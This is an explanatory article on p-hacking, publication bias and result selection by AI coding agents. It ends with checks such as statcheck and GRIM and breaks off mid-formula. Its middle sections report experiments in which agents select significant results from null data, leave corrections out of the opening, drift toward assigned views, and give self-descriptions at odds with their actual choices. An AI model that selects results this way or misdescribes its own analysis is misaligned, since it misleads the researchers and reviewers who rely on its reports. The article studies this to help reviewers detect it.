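# Catching Overclaiming and Weak Statistics in AI-Assisted Empirical Research

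## How statistical evidence gets inflated, and what AI agents change

Overclaiming means stating a conclusion more strongly or more broadly than the evidence in the paper supports. In economics, psychology, medicine and other empirical fields, that evidence is mostly statistical, and an author can make it look stronger than it is without inventing any numbers, simply by analysing the data in several ways and reporting the version that came out best. Researchers have known about this problem for decades, but it has taken a new form now that many of them hand the work to a coding agent, a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and reports results with little supervision. An agent can run dozens of analyses and then draft a well-written paper about one of them, and the paper is often all that a referee or editor sees.

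### P-values, power and effect sizes

Most quantitative papers rest their main claim on a significance test. The analyst starts from a null hypothesis, usually that a treatment does nothing or that two quantities are unrelated, and computes a p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Most fields call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. Because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, though people often read it that way. Even when there is no effect, about one test in twenty will produce a significant result by chance, called a false positive.

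Power is the probability that a test comes out significant when the effect is real. It rises with sample size and effect size. Researchers express effect sizes on several scales. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores, so d = 0.5 means the means differ by half a standard deviation. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the proportion of variance that two variables share.

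A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. In large samples it is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. If the estimated gain is 5 points and the standard error is 2, the interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9. It excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant, but a gain of 1.1 points might not be worthwhile.

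When a study has low power, its significant estimates exaggerate the true effect. Suppose the true gain is 2 points and the standard error is also 2. The estimate is significant only if it lands more than 3.92 points from zero, which happens about 17% of the time. Every significant estimate is therefore at least nearly twice the true gain in magnitude, and a few have the wrong sign. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it occurs even without cheating when readers see mainly the significant estimates.

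### Many tests, one reported result

The 5% error rate holds for one test that the analyst chose in advance. Suppose instead that an analyst runs k independent tests and every null hypothesis is true. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly coming out non-significant. Because the tests are independent, these chances multiply, and the probability that all k come out non-significant is 0.95^k. The probability of at least one false positive is what remains:

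1 − 0.95^k

This probability is 23% for five tests, passes 50% at fourteen, and reaches 64% at twenty.

P-hacking exploits this arithmetic by trying analysis paths until one is statistically significant, then reporting it as if it had been the only one. An analysis path is the full set of choices that turns a dataset into one reported result: outcome, sample, exclusions, controls, model and test. Different paths through the same data overlap, so the formula for independent tests overstates the risk from a given number of paths. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) estimated this risk in practice by simulating experiments with no effect. The basic design had two groups of 20. For each kind of flexibility, the study generated 15,000 random samples and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave p below 0.05.

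| What the analyst may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| A. Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C. Control for gender, or for its interaction with treatment, or neither | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any pair, or the trend | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

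Three independent tests would give a false-positive rate of 14%. The tests in row A overlap, which lowers the rate to 9.5%, still almost twice the nominal 5%. Checking the data repeatedly raises the rate more than the single extra look in row B. An analyst who starts with 10 people per group, tests again each time one person is added to each group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group will find a false effect 22% of the time.

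Simmons and colleagues also used the trick in an experiment with real people. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. Using genuine data and a standard test that adjusted for fathers' ages, the researchers found that the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040).

Choices like these rarely feel like cheating, because the alternatives are all defensible. Simmons and colleagues looked through about 30 articles in one psychology journal and found researchers discarding reaction times as "too slow" above cutoffs that ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these cutoffs might be reasonable, so an analyst who wants a particular answer can choose one that favors it and sincerely believe the choice was right.

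A p-value can be wrong even when the analyst ran only one test. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths. An analyst with no intent to mislead chooses among many defensible analyses based on the data, and would have run a different test if the data had come out differently. *P-hacking and the garden of forking paths* illustrates the idea with a psychology article on ovulation and voting in the 2012 US presidential election. The article reported that ovulation made single women more liberal and married women more conservative. The researchers had to decide which days of the month counted as peak fertility, whether to count unmarried women with partners as single or married (they chose married), whom to exclude for irregular cycles, and which interactions to examine. With that many choices, significant comparisons would turn up even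 in pure noise. A referee therefore can't rule out the problem by asking how many tests were run.

Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting a pattern found in the data as if it had been predicted. Say a drug shows no benefit overall but seems to help patients over 60. If the researchers then write an introduction that predicts a benefit in that group, readers will think the data confirmed a prediction made in advance.

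### Publication bias and preregistration

Publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often than null ones, also inflates evidence. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models, checked against expert coding, to extract information from 101,475 articles in 156 political science journals. Among articles that used statistical methods, fewer than 2% had abstracts that reported only null findings, while over 90% had abstracts that highlighted a significant one. Using a simple model of how many null results should exist, they estimate that a significant result is ten to a hundred times more likely to be published than a null one. They cannot tell whether this is because journals reject null results or because authors don't submit them or put them in an appendix, but the effect on readers is much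 the same.

The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated analysis plan before they know the results. If they follow the plan, the number of tests is known and the p-value means what it should. A stricter version is the registered report, in which a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the results exist. Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary articles had significant results, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers choosing the format for riskier hypotheses may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Ordinary preregistration does less. In the political science data, preregistered studies were only modestly more likely to report null or mixed findings, and earlier work in economics found little benefit from registration without a clear analysis plan.

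When no plan exists, disclosure is the fallback. Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors list every variable they collected and every condition they ran. They also proposed that authors who drop observations report the result with those observations included, and that authors who add a control variable report the result without it. These disclosures would take only a few extra sentences, and referees can already ask for them.

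### The replication crisis

If these practices are common, many published results should fail when someone tests the same claim on fresh data. In 2015, a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 studies from leading journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. Findings like these became known as the "replication crisis." Dolan (2026) points out in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* that the newest results suggest psychology was never a special case.

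Those results come from a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. The replications gave a significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of papers. Success rates by discipline ranged from 42.5% to 63.1%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Small replication samples are a poor explanation for the failures, because the median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original one.

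The effects were seldom as large in the replications as in the original studies. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the share of variance explained fell by about four fifths. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because the project selected only positive results to replicate, and chance inflates some of those.

The failure of half the replications does not mean that half the original effects were false. The project's replication rate ranges from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the same data in which one original study and one replication often did not provide enough information to settle whether an effect is real. When the reanalysis combined each pair using methods that correct for bias in the original, it rejected the null hypothesis in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, and the combined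 estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original. Many published effects therefore probably exist but are much smaller than reported, and a referee can reasonably expect the same of any single significant result.

In economics and political science, the original data and code mostly reproduce the published numbers. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, could computationally reproduce more than 85% of published claims, and 72% of significant estimates stayed significant, with the same sign, when they varied the analysis. The results for psychology are worse, at least for the steps before the final model. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), independent teams reworked 64 articles that the journal published in 2024 and 2025.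 They could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. The difference lies in cleaning, exclusions and the construction of variables, where much of the forking also happens.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Replication tests a claim on new data. Another kind of study gives the same data to different analysts to show how much the results depend on their choices. The best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. All the teams had the same data on 146,028 player-referee pairs. Their estimates, as odds ratios (where 1 means no difference), ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations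 of control variables. Differences in the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and the teams' ratings of each other's work did not readily explain the variation in results.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, went further and tried to remove every reason to p-hack. They gave 73 teams international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each team submitted its analysis plan before running its models, and every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the result. The teams produced 1,253 usable models. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as hypothesized, 16.9% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of 89 conclusions, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data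 in 12. Breznau and colleagues then catalogued the teams' modelling decisions and personal characteristics, but these left 95.2% of the variance in the numerical results unexplained.

A good objection to both studies is that some of the spread in their results reflects different questions rather than different answers to one question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, notes that the immigration teams were testing several hypotheses at once, since the data held at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, on matters as different as pensions and housing. The football question was also vague. It could mean whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards, which takes a simple comparison, or whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently, which requires adjusting for position and much else. The objection makes the social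 sciences look better, but it should do little to reassure a peer reviewer, because a vaguely worded question gives an author more analyses to choose from.

Brain imaging has a similar record. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes 70 teams that tested the same nine hypotheses on the same set of scans. No two teams prepared the images in the same way.

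The broadest evidence, from *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), shows a milder problem. At least five independent analysts reanalysed each of 100 claims, one per published study. Only 34% of the reanalyses landed within 0.05 of the original Cohen's d, and 57% landed within 0.2. But 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite effect. For a typical claim, the choice of analysis changes the size of the effect considerably but rarely reverses its direction. When a result is near the significance threshold, even a modest change in size can change whether it is significant.

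### What coding agents change

The football and immigration projects each needed dozens of volunteer teams to explore the possible analyses of one dataset. Time used to limit how many analyses one person could try, but a single researcher with a coding agent can now cover much of the same ground as those teams. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability*, an overview from before agents were in use, already described the incentive to do so, calling it "a highly profitable strategy" to search small datasets for significant and surprising results.

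The cost of that time has fallen sharply. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) compared agents with ordinary chatbots on statistical programming. Each additional correct answer from an agent cost between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model. The agents also eliminated nearly all the failures in which a script crashes or returns incomplete results, but only about half of the silent failures, in which the script runs and returns a wrong value. The remaining errors are thus mostly ones that nobody notices without checking the code.

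*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) sets out formally why p-values become unreliable when agents choose the analysis. If an analysis q is fixed in advance and its null hypothesis is true, a valid test gives a p-value at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. If an agent picks q after inspecting the data, the relevant quantity is the probability of such a p-value given that the agent picked q, which can exceed 5%. In the paper's example, an agent studying the minimum wage can look at teenagers or adults. If it reports on teenagers because the effect looked larger there, the p-value will overstate the evidence, even if the code is flawless and the description accurate. This is selection, meaning any dependence of the reported analysis on how its result looked, whether deliberate or not. Using simulated data with no effects, Gunsilius and colleagues found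 that agents do select, sometimes heavily.

It is uncertain how many papers this affects. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 had tried generative AI in their research, and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Use was far higher among economists (39%) and political scientists (25%) than in public health (6%) or education (4%), and it was most common among doctoral students and postdocs. Agent users had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but had not submitted more papers to journals. They may already have been more productive before they started using agents.

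The survey has weaknesses as a measure of the whole profession. Anthropic sells the most popular of these agents, and it recruited respondents by offering access to its product, which will have attracted people already curious about AI. But the question covered only command-line tools, so it missed researchers who use agents through desktop applications. Agents have also improved since March, and current use is probably higher.

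AI agents also write fluently. In the survey, only a third of AI users had used it to draft prose, mostly in economics and management. But when an agent does write the text, it describes a hasty analysis in the same confident, orderly English as a careful one, so referees can no longer take clumsy writing as a hint of careless work.

AI agents can help the reviewer in one way, by making the choices behind an analysis easier to examine. When a human analyst tries a regression and abandons it, usually no record survives, and within months even the analyst may forget it. An agent's work can leave a session log, which records its prompts, code, outputs and discarded analyses. An agent is also a program, so someone can reset it and run it again on altered data to see whether it makes the same choices. Neither helps unless the researchers keep the log and share it. A log of one session also leaves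 out the other sessions, including any in which a researcher disliked the answer and reworded the prompt.

### The invented manuscript

The following manuscript, drafted by a coding agent, is an invented example for trying out the checks. The paper reports a trial of an AI tutor in which 40 students had the tutor and a comparison group of 40 did not. The outcome is the score on a 10-item quiz, marked in whole points. The mean is 7.46 in the tutor group and 6.60 in the comparison group, with a standard deviation of 1.84 in both. The paper reports a t-test, a standard comparison of two means, with t(78) = 2.08 and p = 0.041, where 78 is the number of students minus the number of groups. According to the abstract, the tutor "improves learning through epistemic pacing".

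## How often AI agents select the results they report

Coding agents often select which results to report when a request gives them a reason to, but the rate varies greatly across models and tasks. The experiments that measured it mostly date from 2026, and some of their results already don't hold for newer models.

### Requests for a compelling finding

Selection is easiest to measure on data in which every effect is zero, because any significant result is then false. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment-support programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them in the programme, and nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers told the agent that a team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, invited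 it to explore the data, and asked it to explain its choice and discuss the alternatives. A codebook specified a regression of one outcome on programme membership but let the agent choose the outcome, follow-up date, sample and control variables.

Had each agent fixed its analysis in advance, about 5 reports in 100 would have been significant. The four agents did this instead:

| Agent | Reports with p ≤ 0.05 | Tests it said it ran (median) | Significant reports that applied a correction for many tests | Significant reports with the correction in the opening |
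|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 96% | 10% |

Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate and ran the most tests. Among several hundred tests, a few will nearly always be significant by chance, so Opus 5.5 probably had a false positive it could have reported most of the time and often did not lead with it.

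The code was sound. In a companion experiment, the programs that GPT-6-Luna wrote for its chosen analyses gave significant results on only 4.1 to 5.9% of fresh datasets with no effect, as a valid test should. A referee who reruns such a program on the original data will reproduce the published number and find no mistake.

Agents might behave oddly on simulated data, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the exercise with data from three published studies: a trial of a workplace wellness programme, a trial of an information video for working mothers, and a survey experiment on ethical shopping. They reshuffled the treatment assignments in the two trials and added an imaginary treatment to the survey, which made the true effect zero in each. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 99 of 102 datasets.

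They also ran the simulation with a real effect, a 6.2 percentage point rise in employment after 12 months. A pre-specified test of that outcome detected the effect in 79% of datasets. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in all 99 datasets, but in 12 of them it led with an outcome that the programme had not changed. A significant result from the pre-specified test is about 16 times as likely when the effect is real as when it is absent (79% against 5%). A significant result from GPT-6-Luna is about equally likely either way (100% against 98%), so after this selection a reviewer learns almost nothing from the fact that a result is significant.

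These rates apply to one kind of request, which Gunsilius and colleagues consider mild pressure. Many researchers probably type something similar, but an agent given a complete analysis plan has far less to choose from. Readers seldom know which kind of request produced a paper. The invented tutor manuscript reports p = 0.041 but doesn't describe the prompt, so its reviewer can't yet tell whether the agent was testing a plan or looking for something to report.

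### Why the agents' own corrections do not repair this

The agents often noticed that they had run many tests, and three of the four applied a correction such as Bonferroni's or Holm's to nearly all their significant findings. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, multiplies a p-value by the number of tests. Holm's is a little more lenient overall but treats the smallest p-value the same way.

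Few readers would have noticed. The p-value that an agent returned as its main result was never the corrected one, and the correction appeared in the opening of only 7 to 25% of significant reports. Between 31 and 85% of the openings, depending on the agent, gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding. (Calling it "exploratory" did not count as a reason.)

Moving the corrected number to the top would help, but it would not make the number right. A Bonferroni or Holm correction is valid when the analyst fixes the list of tests before seeing the data and includes in it every analysis they might have reported had the data looked different. An agent counts only the tests it ran, and the data influenced which tests those were, so the correction does not solve the garden of forking paths problem.

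Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Card and Krueger's survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, conducted before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. They asked agents for the most statistically compelling finding they could defend. GPT-6.1-Sol reported an effect on employment with p = 0.027, counted 26 tests and corrected the p-value to 0.70, which is no longer significant. When the researchers reran it on random subsets of the restaurants, it counted between 6 and 194 tests, and at least a quarter of the runs settled on an analysis that was not among the original 26. Across all the reruns it reported 129 distinct analyses. A valid list would need to include at least those, so the original list was too short, but a Bonferroni correction for only 38 tests already raises 0.027 to 1.

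Corrections of this sort can also discard real effects. In 49 simulated datasets with a moderate true effect, GPT-6.1-Sol chose the same analysis each time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the runs and for none in the other 9. The effect stayed significant in 30 of the 49 runs. It would have stayed significant in 39 under a correction based on how the agent's choice of analysis depends on the data, which is the idea behind the replay correction that Gunsilius and colleagues propose. Some uncorrected runs kept findings with p-values in the same range as those of findings that corrected runs discarded, so whether the effect counted as significant depended partly on whether the agent happened to apply a correction.

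### Opinions and the search for support

An agent may also lean towards an answer when nobody has asked for a striking one. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance of gut bacteria affects body mass. Each agent's belief came from a persona, a short paragraph in its instructions. Every agent also received the same directive to analyse the data rigorously, and no instruction mentioned p-hacking or a preferred result. The agents were Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 runs for each persona on each question. In each run, the agent completed ten rounds of ten statistical models, then picked one of its 100 analysis paths to report. A run took about 15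 minutes and cost $1.68.

The agents' immigration results can be compared with those of human researchers. In the immigration project, 42 teams had stated a view on immigration policy, and the average estimates of those for and against immigration differed by 0.028. This means that, for the same one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in welfare support were 2.8 percentage points apart. The agents' gap was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. The gap in statistical significance was far larger among agents than among humans. Miao and colleagues put the gap in z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) at 5.7 for agents and 0.6 for humans. Gunsilius and colleagues read a smaller agent gap of 4.2 from a figure in Miao and colleagues' paper, which is still seven times the human gap.

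Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes. The two camps of agents still disagreed in the expected direction, with a gap of 0.008, so their analytical choices must have produced the gap.

Because the agents logged all 100 analyses, the researchers could see where the gap arose. In the first round, the opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. Each agent then used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and their average results drifted apart. Miao and colleagues call this part exploration. At the end, the one analysis an agent chose to report was closer to its persona's belief than the average analysis in its last round, which widened the gap further. Exploration and the final choice both contributed substantially on every question.

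The logs also show how an agent's exploration can drift toward its own view without any obviously bad step. Two agents ran basic regressions and found similar small negative associations between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate, so it looked at changes within countries instead. That is a good reason to try another model, but an agent whose first estimate supports its view has no occasion to think of it. Estimates also varied with the measure of immigration. They tended to be negative when analyses used the stock of immigrants in a country and positive when they used the yearly flow, and pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using the flow.

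A reviewer can therefore still be misled after obtaining the full list of analyses behind a paper. The list can show that an author reported the most favourable of 100 results, but the 100 may themselves be skewed in one direction.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), casts some doubt on how much an agent's belief in a hypothesis alone affects what it reports. Its 4,946 runs used four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The three datasets were the football red cards, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys with questions about television news. Each agent was given one of five personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. The other two told the agent to seek support for the hypothesis, but one kept it within conventional practice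 and the other openly encouraged p-hacking.

AI agents declared the hypothesis supported in a larger share of runs when given the most confirmation-seeking persona than when given the most sceptical one. The difference was 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 points on the programming trial. Most of it came from the instructions to seek support. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference.

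This is hard to reconcile with the result of Miao and colleagues. The difference can't be entirely due to Bertran and colleagues telling their agents exactly which quantity to estimate, because Miao and colleagues found a similar gap when they fixed the quantity too. The compulsory search is a more likely reason. Agents with opposing beliefs agreed after ten models and disagreed after a hundred, so an agent's belief may have little effect on its result if it stops early. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly.

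Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on four published papers with null results. Whether the agents complied with explicit requests to p-hack depended on how the requests were framed, so an author's assurance that the model would have refused is weak evidence that the results were not p-hacked.

### Why the selected analyses pass review

Reviewers passed most of the opposing analyses. Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review all 160 final analyses, and it passed 137, or 86%. Neither side of any question did significantly worse than the other in this AI review. The researchers also gave 40 randomly chosen analyses to people with doctoral-level statistical training who did not know that an AI had done the work. Each analysis had three of these reviewers, and a majority passed 31 of the 40, or 78%.

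Each reviewer received the question, a description of the data, and a summary of the outcome, sample, control variables, model and method of inference, which is roughly what a published paper provides. They had to say whether any major methodological error made the estimate untrustworthy as an answer to the question, and for most of these analyses the correct answer was no. The summary left out the other 99 analyses, so the reviewers could not tell from it that the one they saw had been selected. Another agent had also critiqued and revised each analysis before the review, which will have removed some of the clumsier errors.

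The human pass rate is approximate. With 40 analyses, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 88%. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal, and the average reviewer passed 69%. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40.

Newer agents pass such reviews even more often, but they still select the results they report. GPT-6.1-Sol found no major error in 98.5% of nearly 3,000 analyses that GPT-6-Luna ran on subsets of the restaurant data. GPT-6-Luna was between 2 and 12.6 times as likely to choose a given measure of employment, or a given way of treating restaurant chains, when that option produced the most significant result.

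An auditor can detect more by reading the whole session. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, to check the complete transcript of every run, including code and intermediate output. It rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. The rejection rate was 21 to 23% for the neutral persona and the two that merely held a view, compared with 53% and 57% for the two that sought confirmation. Agents under pressure to find support evidently made more outright mistakes, and a transcript exposes many of these. But the persona still shifted the conclusions among the runs that passed.

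### Agents that agree with each other

In the Finance Crowd Analysis Project (#fincap), 164 human teams tested the same six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions and found that its estimates were markedly less spread out than the human ones. This seems at first to be evidence against frequent selection by AI agents, since one might expect more spread if they were constantly searching for good results.

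The agents agreed because they made the same choices. GPT-5.2 mostly measured change over time by fitting a straight-line trend to the raw values, while human teams also used average percentage changes or logarithms. It rarely used daily figures, and it seldom removed outliers or the opening and closing periods of the trading day, though a fair number of humans did. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices. On the hypotheses that required more decisions, the AI estimates were also shifted away from the human ones. Huang and colleagues call these shifts errors, but they don't claim that the humans were right, and they note that some human choices probably introduce bias too.

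The experiment also provides little evidence about selection. The trading data were confidential, so GPT-5.2 never received them. It wrote code from a description of the dataset, the researchers' system ran the code locally, and the model revised it when the code crashed or left results missing. An agent in this setup has little opportunity to see an unwelcome estimate and try something else. The narrow spread reflects the model's habits when it can see very little of the data or results.

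Even the habits may not carry over to other agents. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about market quality, using ten years of New York trading data for a large stock-index fund. The agents' results varied considerably, largely because they chose different measures. For instance, some measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares.

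A paper may report that several agents independently reached the same answer. If the agents run on the same model or closely related models, a shared tendency toward that answer could explain the agreement just as well as the answer being correct.

### Restraint that comes and goes

The same model can select results heavily on one dataset and hardly at all on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported a false significant finding in 74 of 100 simulated trials, but on the restaurant data it declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result in 97% of runs, although the prompt had asked for it. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate a selection multiplier for each agent, which is its chance of choosing an analysis when the result looks favourable, divided by its chance of choosing that analysis overall. Sonnet's multiplier was 1.00, meaning no selection, while the three GPT agents they tested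 had multipliers between 1.7 and 2.0. Sonnet named Card and Krueger in about a fifth of its sessions, so it may have selected less because it recognised a famous dataset, but disguising the data barely changed the result.

An agent's own account of its conduct is not much help either. In another test, GPT-6-Luna received the immigration data, and a fictional group that favoured more open immigration asked it for the most compelling finding for a policy brief. The agent estimated one regression for each of six welfare questions. In its log, it described this as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but it then picked the question on unemployment support because that had "the clearest negative estimate". On resampled data, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result looked at least as strong as the original. The finding was unwelcome to the client, so flattery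 doesn't explain the choice, and the agent seems to have favoured the result for its clarity.

Assigned opinions no longer appear to affect the results that newer agents report. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment of Miao and colleagues with the original prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved as before, with 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents finding a significant effect in the direction of their belief. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. Alizadeh et al. (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, likewise could not distinguish the results of Claude Code and Codex in a biased condition from those in the default one. Gunsilius and colleagues cite work by Queen and Zou in which most findings about language models shrank or vanished within 15 months of publication.

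Newer models can still select the results they report. GPT-6-Luna ignored its assigned opinion on immigration, but it produced a significant result in 97 of 99 trials of a programme that had no effect. Its behaviour depended far more on the request than on the opinion, so the exact prompt is one of the most useful things a reviewer can ask an author to disclose.

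## Checking that the reported numbers are possible and traceable

A reviewer can catch some errors with only the paper and a calculator, because the numbers in an empirical paper constrain one another. A test statistic determines its p-value, the size of a group limits what its average score can be, and two means with their standard deviations determine the t-statistic. These checks take minutes. Tracing a number to the file it came from takes longer and requires the authors' output, but it catches wrong numbers that are arithmetically possible.

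### Recomputing the p-value

Any spreadsheet can turn a t-statistic and its degrees of freedom into a p-value. In Excel, T.DIST.2T(2.08, 78) returns 0.041. A free program called statcheck, which also has a web version by Nuijten and Epskamp (2024), does the same for a whole article. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe how it works in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. The program converts the article to plain text and searches for t, F, r, chi-square and Z tests reported in American Psychological Association style, such as "t(78) = 2.08, p = .041". It then recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one. A mismatch is called an inconsistency, or a gross inconsistency if the two p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05.

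The comparison has to allow for rounding. Statcheck accepts the result "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives p = 0.055, because the unrounded t could be anywhere between 1.95 and 2.05, and a t of 2.05 gives p = 0.0498.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on articles from eight psychology journals, and it found 258,105 test results in 16,695 of them. About half of those articles (49.6%) had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% grossly so. Gross errors were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as non-significant (0.97%). This may be because authors check welcome results less carefully, or because journals are more likely to publish a result that a mistake has made significant. Readers can't tell from a mismatch which number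 is wrong. In "F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001", for example, the F may have a misplaced decimal point.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the program's flags. In 2016 it flagged two papers co-authored by the psychologist Thomas Schmidt. His response, *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016), objected that the program cannot handle corrected p-values. Some corrections for repeated measurements raise the p-value, but authors usually still print the original degrees of freedom, so the program flags a correct result as inconsistent. It also fails to flag results that omit a necessary correction. In one of his papers, 14 of the program's 18 flags were false alarms, and in the other, 16 of 17 were.

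Statcheck's developers replied with *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They found that, depending on the settings, the program detected 85.3 to 100% of inconsistent results and correctly cleared 96.0 to 100% of consistent ones. They conceded that corrections are more common than they had first estimated, but showed that these do not explain the high error rates in psychology. Schmidt concluded from the same data that the program catches only 51.8% of errors and that only 60.4% of its flags are correct.

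Both sets of figures can be true. Among 1,120 tests, statcheck flagged 29 real errors and 19 correct results, and it failed to recognise 435 tests. Schmidt's lower detection rate appears to count errors in the unrecognised tests as misses. His other figure is low because only about 5% of the tests contained an error, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms relative to real errors. When statcheck flags a result, a reviewer should check the methods section for a statistical correction or a one-sided test before writing to the author.

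When *statcheck* reports no errors, it may simply have found no results to check. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short strings. It missed results in which a semicolon replaced the comma, an effect size came before the p-value, or the degrees of freedom stood outside the brackets. It also mistook many unfamiliar statistics for chi-square. The program generally skips tables, where economists and political scientists put most of their results. Nuijten and Epskamp (2026) have since updated *statcheck*, so some of these faults may be gone, but a reviewer should still compare the number of results it found with the number in the paper. A reviewer can check a regression table by hand by dividing each coefficient by its standard error. In a large sample, a ratio beyond about 1.96 in either direction corresponds to p < 0.05.

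Journals that use the program seem to publish fewer errors. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two psychology journals that adopted it with two similar journals that did not, using more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that adopted it, but those journals chose to adopt it and may have been improving in other ways.

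The invented tutor manuscript passes this check because its reported p-value of 0.041 is consistent with its t of 2.08. Before rounding, t could have been any value from 2.075 to 2.085, which gives a p-value between 0.040 and 0.041.

### Testing whether a mean is possible

If every score is a whole number, the scores must add up to a whole number, and this restricts the possible means. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, turned this fact into a check, whose name stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Suppose a paper reports a mean M, to D decimal places, for N people. Then there must be a whole number S, the total of the scores, such that:

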